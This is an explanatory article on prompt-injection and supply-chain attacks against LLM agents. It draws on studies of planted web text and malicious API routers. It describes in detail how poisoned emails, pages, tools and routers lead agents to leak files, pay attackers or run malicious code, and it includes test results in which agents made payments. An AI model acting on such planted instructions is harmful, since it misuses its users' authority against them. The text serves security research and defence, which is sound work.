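# Runtime-dependency attacks on LLM agents: poisoned inputs, tool results and lasting compromise

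## How an agent takes in outside content

A runtime-dependency attack targets an AI agent through the material the agent reads while it works. Such agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, and they can also search the web, open files, send mail and run code. This work requires them to read pages, messages and documents by strangers. A runtime dependency is any outside content or capability that an agent picks up during a task and that affects its behaviour. A stranger who controls one can sometimes steer the agent without access to the model, the developer's instructions or the computer on which the agent runs.

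Security researchers have discussed the underlying weakness, called prompt injection, since 2022. Agents made it more serious because an agent that follows a stranger's text may send out or delete a file, while a chatbot would write something wrong.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. Bolin (2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and other agents work in much the same way. The program combines the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The program, not the model, carries out the call, appends the output (the tool result) to the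 text and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

Everything the model receives when it produces its next step is its context. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin gives cost as the reason, since the provider can reuse its computation for a beginning that has not changed. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, state the rule formally. In simplified form it is

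c_k = c_(k−1) ⊕ (a_k, y_k)

where c_k is the context after round k, a_k is the action that the model chose in that round, y_k is what the tool returned, and ⊕ means "append". The rule only ever adds. (Real systems do shorten a context that has grown too long; Codex replaces it with a condensed version.)

In this example, a user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarize the day's urgent emails. Three messages have arrived. A colleague and the user's building manager each sent one with "urgent" in the subject line, and the third is a shop's newsletter. The table shows the context as the task proceeds, with a letter for each part.

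| Moment | Parts added | Who wrote them | Context now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A: standing instructions and descriptions of three tools (list inbox, open message, send message) | Developer | A B |
| | B: request for a summary of urgent mail | User | |
| After the first call | C: call to list the inbox | Model | A B C D |
| | D: three senders and subject lines | The three senders, in the mail program's layout | |
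| After the second call | E: call to open the colleague's message | Model | A B C D E F |
| | F: a contract, with a note that it needs a signature by five o'clock | Colleague | |
| After the third call | G: call to open the building manager's message | Model | A B C D E F G H |
| | H: notice that the water will be off tomorrow morning | Building manager | |
| End | I: summary of the two messages | Model | A B C D E F G H I |

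The user wrote one of the nine parts. Outsiders wrote nearly all of parts D, F and H, which the assistant needs to do its job.

In an attack, part H still contains the notice about the water, but below it the sender has added a passage asking whatever software processes the mailbox to forward the colleague's contract to an outside address. That passage is the payload, the attacker's content that is meant to change the agent's behaviour. When the model produces its next step, the payload is at the end of the context, while the user's request is six parts back. The model may still write the summary, or it may return a call to the send tool with the contract attached. In that case the program receives a well-formed call to a tool that the developer supplied for sending messages, and executes it. A correct summary can follow, and the user may notice nothing.

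### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed that instruction even when a longer prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. Goodside then put the text into a quoted data format, which seemed to help until Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it.

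In examples of this kind, the attacker types into the system directly, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, someone who is neither the agent's user nor its developer places instructions in content that the agent will read, as with the altered email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, observing that earlier work had assumed the user was the one prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also classified the delivery methods. An attacker can leave the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, or get users to copy it from a page and paste it in themselves. A short first injection can also instruct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

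The indirect form gives the attacker a large practical advantage because one page can reach every agent that reads it, and the user who triggers the attack has done nothing unusual.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A carelessly written website inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, so the visitor can type something that the database reads as a further command. Programmers prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped at first for a similar separation in language models. Four days after his first post, he admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had no reliable remedy. In an April 2023 note on the first post,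 he called the parameterised approach extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Bruce Schneier compares LLMs to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. The problem went away in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel.

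The program turns the model's whole context, including any outside content, into a single sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text), and the model computes which token is likely to come next. Developers label the parts of the context, but these labels are also tokens in that sequence. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool results have a marker too. Training makes the model more likely to follow text under a user's label than text under a tool's label, but no mechanism outside the model enforces the difference. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

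Inside a model, the wording of a text can outweigh its role label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, a "probe", to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the labels affect that activity. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. In four models, the probe still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool result.

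The measure also predicted the agent's behaviour. Ye and colleagues planted the same instruction to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, varying only the framing around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts) was 2% in the group where the probe rated the instruction least like user text and 70% in the group where it rated it most like user text.

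These results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest commercial models have the same internal structure. Training does offer some protection. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a familiar kind of injection succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. But an unfamiliar kind that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts against the same models. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised known attacks without learning to track where a text came from. That seems the most natural explanation, and it means that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

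### What the agent parses and the person does not see

An agent may receive a web page as extracted text, source code or a screenshot, and each format contains different content. The source includes programmers' comments, passages that the styling makes invisible, and descriptions for screen readers. A screenshot omits these but includes any words within pictures. Files can also hold content in places that human readers seldom look at. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term "content injection traps", and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* lists comments, styling code, image metadata and accessibility tags among the places where an attacker can put them.

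Greshake and colleagues showed early on that text hidden from the user can still influence a model. Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page the user had open, and invisible text on that page affected it. They also hid a prompt in an image. David C gives the everyday example of a job applicant who adds to a CV an invisible instruction to approve the candidate, which the recruiter's screening software then reads.

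A person who looks over a page before giving it to an agent has therefore not checked what the agent will read. Attackers often don't need to hide their text anyway, because the user may not read the content at all. In the mailbox example, the user asked for a summary to avoid opening the messages.

### The confused deputy

Most agents would be useless if they were forbidden to act on anything in a tool result, although this would be the simplest rule. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns which file to send only from its search results, so those results must shape its next tool call. The same results may also contain a request to send a copy to someone else, which would add an action the user has not authorised rather than fill in the details of one the user has.

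"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write over the records. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to state which it was using for a particular write.

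The mail assistant fits this description because it has permission to send the user's documents, and whoever wrote part H gets it to send one without having that permission. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a "capability" for each file, a reference that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user could then pass on only the authority they had. David C doubts that the model itself can be repaired in this way and calls it "inherently confusable". On this view, designers should limit what the agent can do and assume that a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow.

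The question of authority also affects how researchers count successful attacks. Their definitions of success differ a good deal, so two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts an attack only if a real tool call goes through and has an outside effect that the user did not authorise. A malicious plan, or a call that a safeguard stops, does not count. Wen and colleagues formally define an injection as poisoned content changing the sequence of actions or of tool results. Taken literally, this definition counts the planted text itself as such a change.

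### How long a compromise lasts

The effect of an injection can last for one step, for one session or for many sessions, a session being one run of an agent, after which its context is cleared. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks in a similar way, by the gap between the arrival of the payload and the harm. (Chu has a fourth class, for attacks through a model's training and for gradual drift, which need no planted text at run time.)

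A payload may alter only the next step, for example by falsifying a summary. But because the loop only appends, the payload stays in the context, and the model processes it again at every later step of the session. If the attacker's passage had been in part F, it would have been present for two further steps instead of one. Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted injections. In runs of four tool calls, the attack succeeded in 60.5% of cases when the poisoned result arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and none in the fourth. They attribute the decline to the payload having fewer chances to work. This is plausible, but the figures probably exaggerate the effect. Tasks with early poisoned content may differ in other ways from those where it comes late. And if the length of a run includes the calls that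 the attacker caused, a successful attack can hardly begin in the last round.

Clearing the context ends this kind of compromise unless the agent has meanwhile saved something it will read again, such as an entry in its persistent memory. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into memory and so outlast the session. Chu explains that such a case is hard to detect because the write and the later read both look like ordinary memory operations, and neither session contains evidence of both.

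## The Man-in-the-Environment adversary

In the mailbox example, the sender of the altered email only had to put text where the agent would come across it. In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attacker a Man-in-the-Environment (MitE) adversary and use the idea to connect prompt injection, memory poisoning and malicious tools. A workshop at the CAI 2026 conference has accepted the paper, which is a survey. The website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the same work under the title *SOK* ("systematization of knowledge"), the usual label in security research for a paper that organizes existing findings.

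### What the attacker can and cannot do

Jiang and colleagues assume that the MitE adversary cannot change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the infrastructure the agent runs on. The adversary can plant content in sources the agent is likely to retrieve, such as web pages, documents and comments. It can also publish a deceptive tool in a public registry, with a description that makes the agent likely to select it. Jiang and colleagues call such an attacker a "runtime supplier", by analogy with someone who maintains a malicious package in an ordinary software registry. They exclude attacks that the user types in.

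The attacker may want the agent to deviate from its task without triggering a safety mechanism, or to leak information from its context. In more serious cases, the agent writes the malicious content back into its environment, where it or another agent will read it later.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) does not use the MitE name, but it also assumes an attacker who cannot alter the model or the program around it. In each of its four scenarios, the attacker controls one thing: the user's request, outside content, the agent's memory, or a skill (a packaged capability that the agent can load). The MitE model, by contrast, excludes malicious users but does not limit the attacker to one route at a time.

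### The travel-agent example

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that books corporate travel. Its task is to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel near the venue.

| Step | What the agent does | Unvetted item |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Receives the request | None |
| Perception | Searches the web for conference hotels in Berlin and reads the top results | The pages, and the ranking that put them first |
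| Reasoning | Processes a blog post that claims one hotel gives a corporate discount through an external API (an interface for other programs) | The claim, and the API |
| Action | Downloads and runs a Python library that the post suggests for using the API | The library's code |

Nobody in this scenario has to be malicious. Jiang and colleagues point out that these items determine what the agent does, even though nobody had vetted them when the company deployed it.

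Suppose, though, that one attacker wrote both the blog post and the library. The attacker could use search engine optimisation to get the post into the top results, as Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023. The post needs only a believable false claim about a discount, not hidden text or a command addressed to the agent, because a good travel agent ought to look for discounts. Once the agent has downloaded the library, the attack no longer depends on language, because the library is an ordinary program that runs with whatever access the agent has to the company's files and accounts.

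A check at any of these steps could stop the attack. For instance, the agent could look for the discount on the hotel's own website, or the company could allow only libraries from an approved list.

### Static and dynamic supply chains

A program's supply chain is all the outside components that go into it. A conventional program names its components in advance, and "dependency resolution" turns each name into a particular file. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a program that imports numpy, a Python library for numerical work. The name leads to one specific file, which developers can identify by its hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), so they can scan or audit it before the program runs.

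The model chooses an agent's dependencies while the agent works, by judging which pages or tools seem to suit the task. Jiang and colleagues call this "stochastic dependency resolution", where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The travel agent's developer never listed the blog or the library as a component. If the search engine had ranked the pages differently, or the model had worded its search differently, the agent might have used neither.

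The results also depend on the machine. Barclay (2026), in *Your Agent's Hidden Supply Chain*, imagines a user who asks an agent on each of two laptops for a chart of last quarter's revenue. On one laptop, the agent finds a database connection and a finance skill, and makes a single network call. On the other, it finds only notes from earlier work, makes about twelve network calls and writes three files. Barclay also imagines an instruction file that tells the agent to ask before it runs anything destructive. In three runs of the same clean-up job, which involves three destructive commands, the agent asks about one of them, then two, then none. A conventional safety library would block the same command every time. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show why Barclay thinks a safety test on one machine doesn't establish that an agent is safe on another.

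Jiang and colleagues use the term "prompt–data isomorphism" for a model's tendency to turn retrieved data into instructions, which it can do because both reach it in the same form. In the travel example, the agent retrieves the sentence about the discount as information and then makes it part of a plan. The paper doesn't define an isomorphism in the mathematical sense, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, so the term is a new name for the mixing of instructions and data that Willison described in 2022.

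Their comparison of the two kinds of supply chain comes to this:

| | Conventional software | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| When dependencies are settled | At build or deployment | During the run |
| Kind of dependency | Code libraries and compiled programs | Retrieved text, APIs and tools |
| Shape of the chain | One direction, without cycles | Cycles |
| What attackers exploit | Flaws in code | The model's interpretation of language |
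| Upstream source | A verified vendor | Whatever source the agent finds |

The row on cycles needs some explanation. Conventional components pass in one direction, from their authors to the programs that include them, and a compromise stops at the last such program. An agent can also supply material. It may save a document to a company wiki, where another agent retrieves it a week later. (If that document carries the attack along with it, Jiang and colleagues speak of a "Viral Agent Loop".)

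The contrast is broadly sound, and others draw it too. disesdi, who writes the newsletter *Angles of Attack*, finds it in a guide to agent security that separates static dependencies from capabilities that agents assemble at runtime. But the table makes conventional software look safer than it is. Jiang and colleagues compare the MitE adversary to the maintainer of a malicious package, and such maintainers succeed because many developers install components from unverified authors. Loading strangers' material at runtime is not new either, since web browsers constantly download and run programs from sites their users have never visited. However, a browser can tell which parts of a page are programs, and it runs them in a sandbox with few permissions. An agent has no equally reliable way to tell instructions from information, and it often acts with its user's full authority.

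### Attacks on the channel: malicious routers

The name "Man-in-the-Environment" alludes to the man-in-the-middle, an attacker who intercepts messages between two parties and reads or alters them. Agents face man-in-the-middle attackers too. Many users reach their model through an LLM API router, a service that passes requests to several model providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks the customer's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, forwards the request under that account and relays the response. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, writes that people use routers to save money, to have a fallback when one model is unavailable, and to get access in regions where buying directly is difficult.

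A router can rewrite a tool call on its way from the model to the program that executes it. If the altered call is still correctly formatted, the program cannot distinguish it from the one the provider sent.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often this happens. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full text of the paper, they connected a coding agent in an isolated test environment to each router, gave it programming tasks, executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious effects. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. They also let the routers see "canary" credentials, which have no legitimate user, so any use of them reveals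 a theft.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a canary credential for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers, or about 2%, therefore injected code. (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a later paper, reports 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently adding the wallet theft to the 17.) One of the two routers with triggers injected code only after the first 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the test never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces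 and communities and left out the private services that large companies use, so the 2% figure should not be applied to those services.

Even a benign router can forward traffic to a malicious one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, which soon became part of other people's relay chains. Traffic from 440 Codex sessions passed through the decoys and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running tool calls without asking for approval. The users had configured only the first router in the chain and could not see the rest.

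### Why encryption does not help against planted content

A malicious router and a MitE adversary can cause the same harm by different means. Suppose the travel agent's model asks for a legitimate library. A router could replace the library's name with that of an attacker's package, a substitution that Liu and colleagues list among their attack types. A MitE adversary could get the same package onto the same computer by recommending it in a blog post. The provider's record of the model's response would differ from what the agent received in the router attack, but would match it in the blog attack, because there the model itself asked for the attacker's package.

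Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit, and authentication confirms who is at the other end of a connection. Together they stop a man-in-the-middle who has intercepted the connection, but not a router, because the user has chosen it as the endpoint. The router decrypts every message and then encrypts it again for the next leg.

Authenticating the response would expose tampering by a router. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, including the name of the tool and the details passed to it, so that the user's program can verify a tool call before running it. They knew of no major provider that offered such signatures. A signature would not prevent a router from copying secrets out of the requests. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes instead to seal the router inside protected hardware and let outsiders check which software is running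 there.

None of this would stop the blog post. An encrypted connection would ensure that the post arrived unaltered, and the provider's signature would confirm that the model had chosen the library. Authentication helps when a company restricts its agent to publishers it has vetted, but the protection then comes mostly from the vetting. Attackers can sign their own packages, and a signature identifies an author without showing that the author is honest.

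One attack can also enable the other. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely known router program that companies can run themselves. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes this to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley cites other reporting that traces it to a stolen publishing credential. In both accounts, a corrupted software component gave the attackers access to every request and response on the affected systems, which put them in the position of a man-in-the-middle.

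### What the framework adds

Jiang and colleagues' framework is useful mainly because it brings together attacks that researchers usually study separately. It divides attacks through data by whether they end with the session or persist in stored records, and attacks through tools by whether they affect the choice of a tool, its code or its use. It connects the two groups because poisoned data can lead to a harmful tool call, and a tool's output can become new data. This connection matters in the travel example because a filter that looks for suspicious instructions might find nothing wrong with the blog post, and a malware scanner would not show why the agent looked for the library.

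The paper offers no new evidence, however. It contains no experiments and no proofs, and its appendix consists of the travel example and two diagrams. The equations are notation, as in its account of how an agent selects a tool:

f(intent) → tool

f(intent + ε) → malicious tool

f is the selection process and ε is text the attacker has placed in tool descriptions or the surrounding context. The second line states that such text can change the selection, but does not give the probability of a change or a condition under which one must occur. The proposed defences also lack detail. They include a component that "mathematically guarantees" the identity of a tool, but the paper gives no construction or proof.

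All the success rates in the paper come from earlier studies. They include 70% for an attack that poisons 0.1% of a document collection and 98% for one that hides instructions in images or sounds. These studies attacked different systems and defined success differently, so the figures cannot show which route is most dangerous.

Some of the attacks in the survey also fall outside its threat model, from which Jiang and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks by users. In MINJA, the attacker plants false records in an agent's memory by sending it ordinary queries, as any user might. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker, usually typing as a user, fills the context with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Both techniques could perhaps be adapted to planted content, but their published success rates do not measure what a MitE adversary could achieve.

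Greshake and colleagues had already described much of the rest in 2023. They introduced indirect injection and its persistence through memory, and showed that planted prompts could control whether and how an application called other services. They also described injections in imported code and injections that spread like worms through email assistants. Jiang and colleagues add an explicit list of what the attacker cannot touch, fuller treatment of tools that an agent finds and selects for itself, and the vocabulary of supply chains. This contribution is modest but practical, because it leads a designer to ask who supplied each item in the context and what that supplier could make the agent do.

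Use of the term has already begun to broaden. Barclay applies it to four scenarios, two of which fit the original definition: a user installs a malicious extension, or an agent finds malicious content in a web search. In the third, the attacker sends prompts through the agent's remote-access feature. In the fourth, which Barclay analyses at length, the attacker has already broken into the computer and edits the agent's files there. This requires far more access than publishing something and waiting. Including such break-ins obscures the model's most useful feature, which is how little access the attacker needs.

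### Is context code?

A model follows planted instructions only some of the time, while a processor carries out every valid instruction it receives. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that "context is code" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Greshake and colleagues had made nearly the same comparison when they wrote that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code". *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) reports 1,700 tests on five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which the less protected systems carried out the injected instructions in up to 49% of cases. These were models of mid-2025, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The framing of an instruction also strongly affects whether a model follows it, as Ye and colleagues found, but has no effect on a processor.

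A simple formula separates what the slogan gets right from what it gets wrong. The expected number of successful attacks from one planted item is

S = N × r × a × h

where N is the number of agent runs, r is the share of runs that take in the item, a is the share of those in which the model acts on it, and h is the share of those actions that no permission rule or other safeguard stops. With invented figures, if one run in a thousand out of a million reads a poisoned page, the model acts on it in 2% of those cases and safeguards stop half of the resulting actions, the attacker succeeds ten times. To treat context as code is to set a to 1. That is a sensible assumption for someone who is deciding what an agent should have permission to do, since the attacker can try many wordings and needs only one success. As a forecast of how much harm planted text will cause, it would give a figure fifty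 times too high in this example.

A model's refusals also lower a only when the planted text is recognisably an instruction that the user did not give. The false discount in the travel example is not an instruction, and an agent that ignored every such claim could not compare hotels. The library that follows is ordinary code, and once the agent has started it, the model has no further chance to refuse.

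Jiang and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities. Laboratory tests can measure a and h for a particular agent, but r depends on how much planted text exists and how often agents come across it.

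## Poisoned web pages found on the public web

In 2026, several research teams published results from searching the public web for text planted to influence AI systems. They found it on thousands of pages, a tiny share of the web. Most of the text is meant to disrupt AI systems, keep them away or get recommended by them, and a small part is meant for theft, fraud or destruction.

### How researchers find planted text

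In April 2026, Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google published *AI threats in the wild*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases common in injections, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions. They then used Gemini, Google's language model, to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

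The phrase search alone would have been useless, because most of its matches came from research papers, tutorials and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

Google's team repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found a relative increase of 32% in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They did not publish the page counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 pages or from 10,000 to 13,200. A single site that copies one text onto many pages could also account for much of it.

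Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) are the best source for absolute numbers. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched for 3,963 phrases across 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. After checking the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Adding data from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

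These counts depend heavily on what a researcher accepts as an injection. Khodayari and colleagues reported 5,408 injections in Common Crawl's HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends ahead of a page. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses in a later Common Crawl edition. She found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Most of the headers addressed to agents point them to a file written for them or to a tool server, according to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026). The earlier count is probably higher because Khodayari's team counted every page on which a header appeared and accepted every match in a header as genuine.

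### What the planted text is for

Some of the text that Google's team found is harmless or even helpful. One page has an instruction for AI assistants to change their tone, and another has a request that they add context to their summaries. Other site owners promote their business or try to keep AI agents out. One owner sends agents to a second page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

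Google's team classified only data theft and destruction as malicious. They found few attempts at theft, and the one example they show was a website author's experiment. Some pages contained commands to delete every file on the user's computer, but the team thought these were unlikely to succeed.

Khodayari and colleagues counted injections by purpose across all three of their sources:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
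|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

One injection can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. Most of the disruptive injections contain requests for random numbers or other nonsense, but 157 contain commands of the kind that delete files or databases. In the Common Crawl part of the sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections themselves. Many of them seem to be objecting to AI companies collecting their pages rather than trying to steal anything.

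The security company Forcepoint published a more alarming selection in the same week as Google. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten examples from live sites:

| Purpose | What the text asks for | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Take money | A $5,000 PayPal payment | Comment in the source code |
| | A donation through a payment link | Page metadata |
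| Steal a secret | An API key, a credential that programs use | Comment in the source code |
| Destroy data | Deletion of what seems to be a backup directory | Visible text |
| Reach a restricted page | A visit to the site's administration page | Comment in the source code |
| Silence the agent | A refusal, on the grounds of a false copyright claim | Hidden element |
| | A refusal, triggered by a counterfeit control code | Comment in the source code |
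| Gain visitors or customers | A referral to a website | Near-transparent text one pixel high |
| | Credit for the author and a suggestion to contact him | Hidden paragraph in the footer |
| Control the output | A set response, perhaps to test which systems obey | Text hidden with a screen-reader style |

The payment request is the most convincing of the ten attacks because it specifies the amount, the address and each step. Several others look like jokes or exercises. The copyright claim includes a request for a poem about corn, and the self-promoting footer includes an instruction to keep mentioning cows. The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. The comment with the counterfeit code has a label containing the words "AI funnies". Sewani reads the label as camouflage, but a simpler explanation is that somebody found the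 comment funny.

Sewani also writes that each case ends with an action in the real world, but his evidence consists of the pages, and he documents no agent that followed their instructions.

### How pages hide text from people

About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of a page that human visitors do not see:

| Hiding place | Why people do not see the text | Which agents can receive it | Injections |
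|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | The browser processes them without displaying them | Those whose page-fetching tool passes headers to the model | 7,887 |
| Comments in the source code | The browser skips them | Those that read source code | 675 |
| Metadata and structured data | They serve search engines and link previews | Those that read source code or extract these fields | 2,217 |
| Text hidden by styling | It is too small, too faint, covered or outside the visible area | Those that read source code or extracted text | 2,703 |

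For the last row, Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in a browser and inspected how each injection appeared. The most common method of hiding the text was to give it almost the same colour as its background (2,397 cases). Other methods were to cover it with another element (1,860), place it outside the visible part of the window (1,802) or shrink the letters to a pixel or less (1,358). Many pages combined several methods.

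Web designers legitimately use styles intended for screen readers to give blind visitors descriptions that sighted visitors do not need. An agent that extracts the page's text usually receives these descriptions too, and a person reviewing the source code has little reason to find them suspicious.

A script can also produce the text after the page has loaded, so a stored copy of the source may not contain it in readable form. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers such dynamic methods. According to OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, Unit 42 identified 22 techniques in all and found the first known attempt to get a malicious advertisement past an AI reviewer.

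Text that an attacker hides from people may not reach the model either. A tool that passes on only the body of a page drops everything in the headers, and a tool that takes a screenshot drops nearly everything in the table. Visible text avoids this problem but risks discovery, though the risk may be small on a page that few people read.

### How search results bring an agent to the page

An agent that searches the web usually opens results near the top. Attackers can exploit this with search poisoning, an older technique of filling a malicious page with words people are likely to search for. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published around the start of July 2026, describes two campaigns that combined search poisoning with hidden instructions. Zscaler, like Forcepoint, sells security products.

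The first campaign used a page posing as documentation for a fake Python library. The attacker filled it with search terms about installing and troubleshooting the library, and no genuine documentation competed for those searches. Hidden text and structured data presented a $3 licence as the normal way to resolve an error message and gave a link for paying by card. The page also contained code for sending a small sum in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to the attacker's wallet, then displayed a worthless API key. Human visitors were offered the same payment options, so the page could deceive developers too.

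The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. To fool search engines, its page was full of search terms such as the service's name and "login", and its structured data falsely named the real company as publisher. Fooling the search engine alone would gain the attacker little if a model then compared the results and rejected the page, so hidden text told the model to treat the fake address as the authoritative site and put it first.

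An attacker can also take advantage of an established site's ranking by posting there. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found 2,124 injections in material such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 220 in comments and other user contributions. Injections were generally less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, so an agent that opens only well-known sites should encounter fewer of them.

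Zscaler tested both pages on an agent that could run on any of 26 language models. For the payment page, it gave the agent a browser and a payment tool with no spending limits, in a sandbox where no real money could move. The agent paid when running on four of the models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how often the agent paid on each model, so the 15% result is a share of models, not the probability that an agent will pay.

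In the DeBank test, the agent had to decide which addresses it could trust. No model accepted the fake site when the official one was available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when its other sources did not include the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. This suggests that giving the agent the correct address is a simple precaution for a company that already knows which site its agent should use.

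### Why a poisoned page may do no harm

Text planted on a web page causes a harmful action only if an agent retrieves the page, the text survives parsing and reaches the model, the model follows it, and the agent has a tool with enough authority to do the damage. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) note in *Influence Is Not Authority* that other researchers study retrieval as a problem in its own right.

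The probabilities in this table are invented. Each one applies only to the runs that passed the step before.

| Step | Invented probability | Runs left out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the page | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| The text survives parsing | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| The model follows the text | 0.02 | 100 |
| The agent has a suitable tool, and no safeguard stops the call | 0.1 | 10 |

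The overall probability is the product of the four:

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000001

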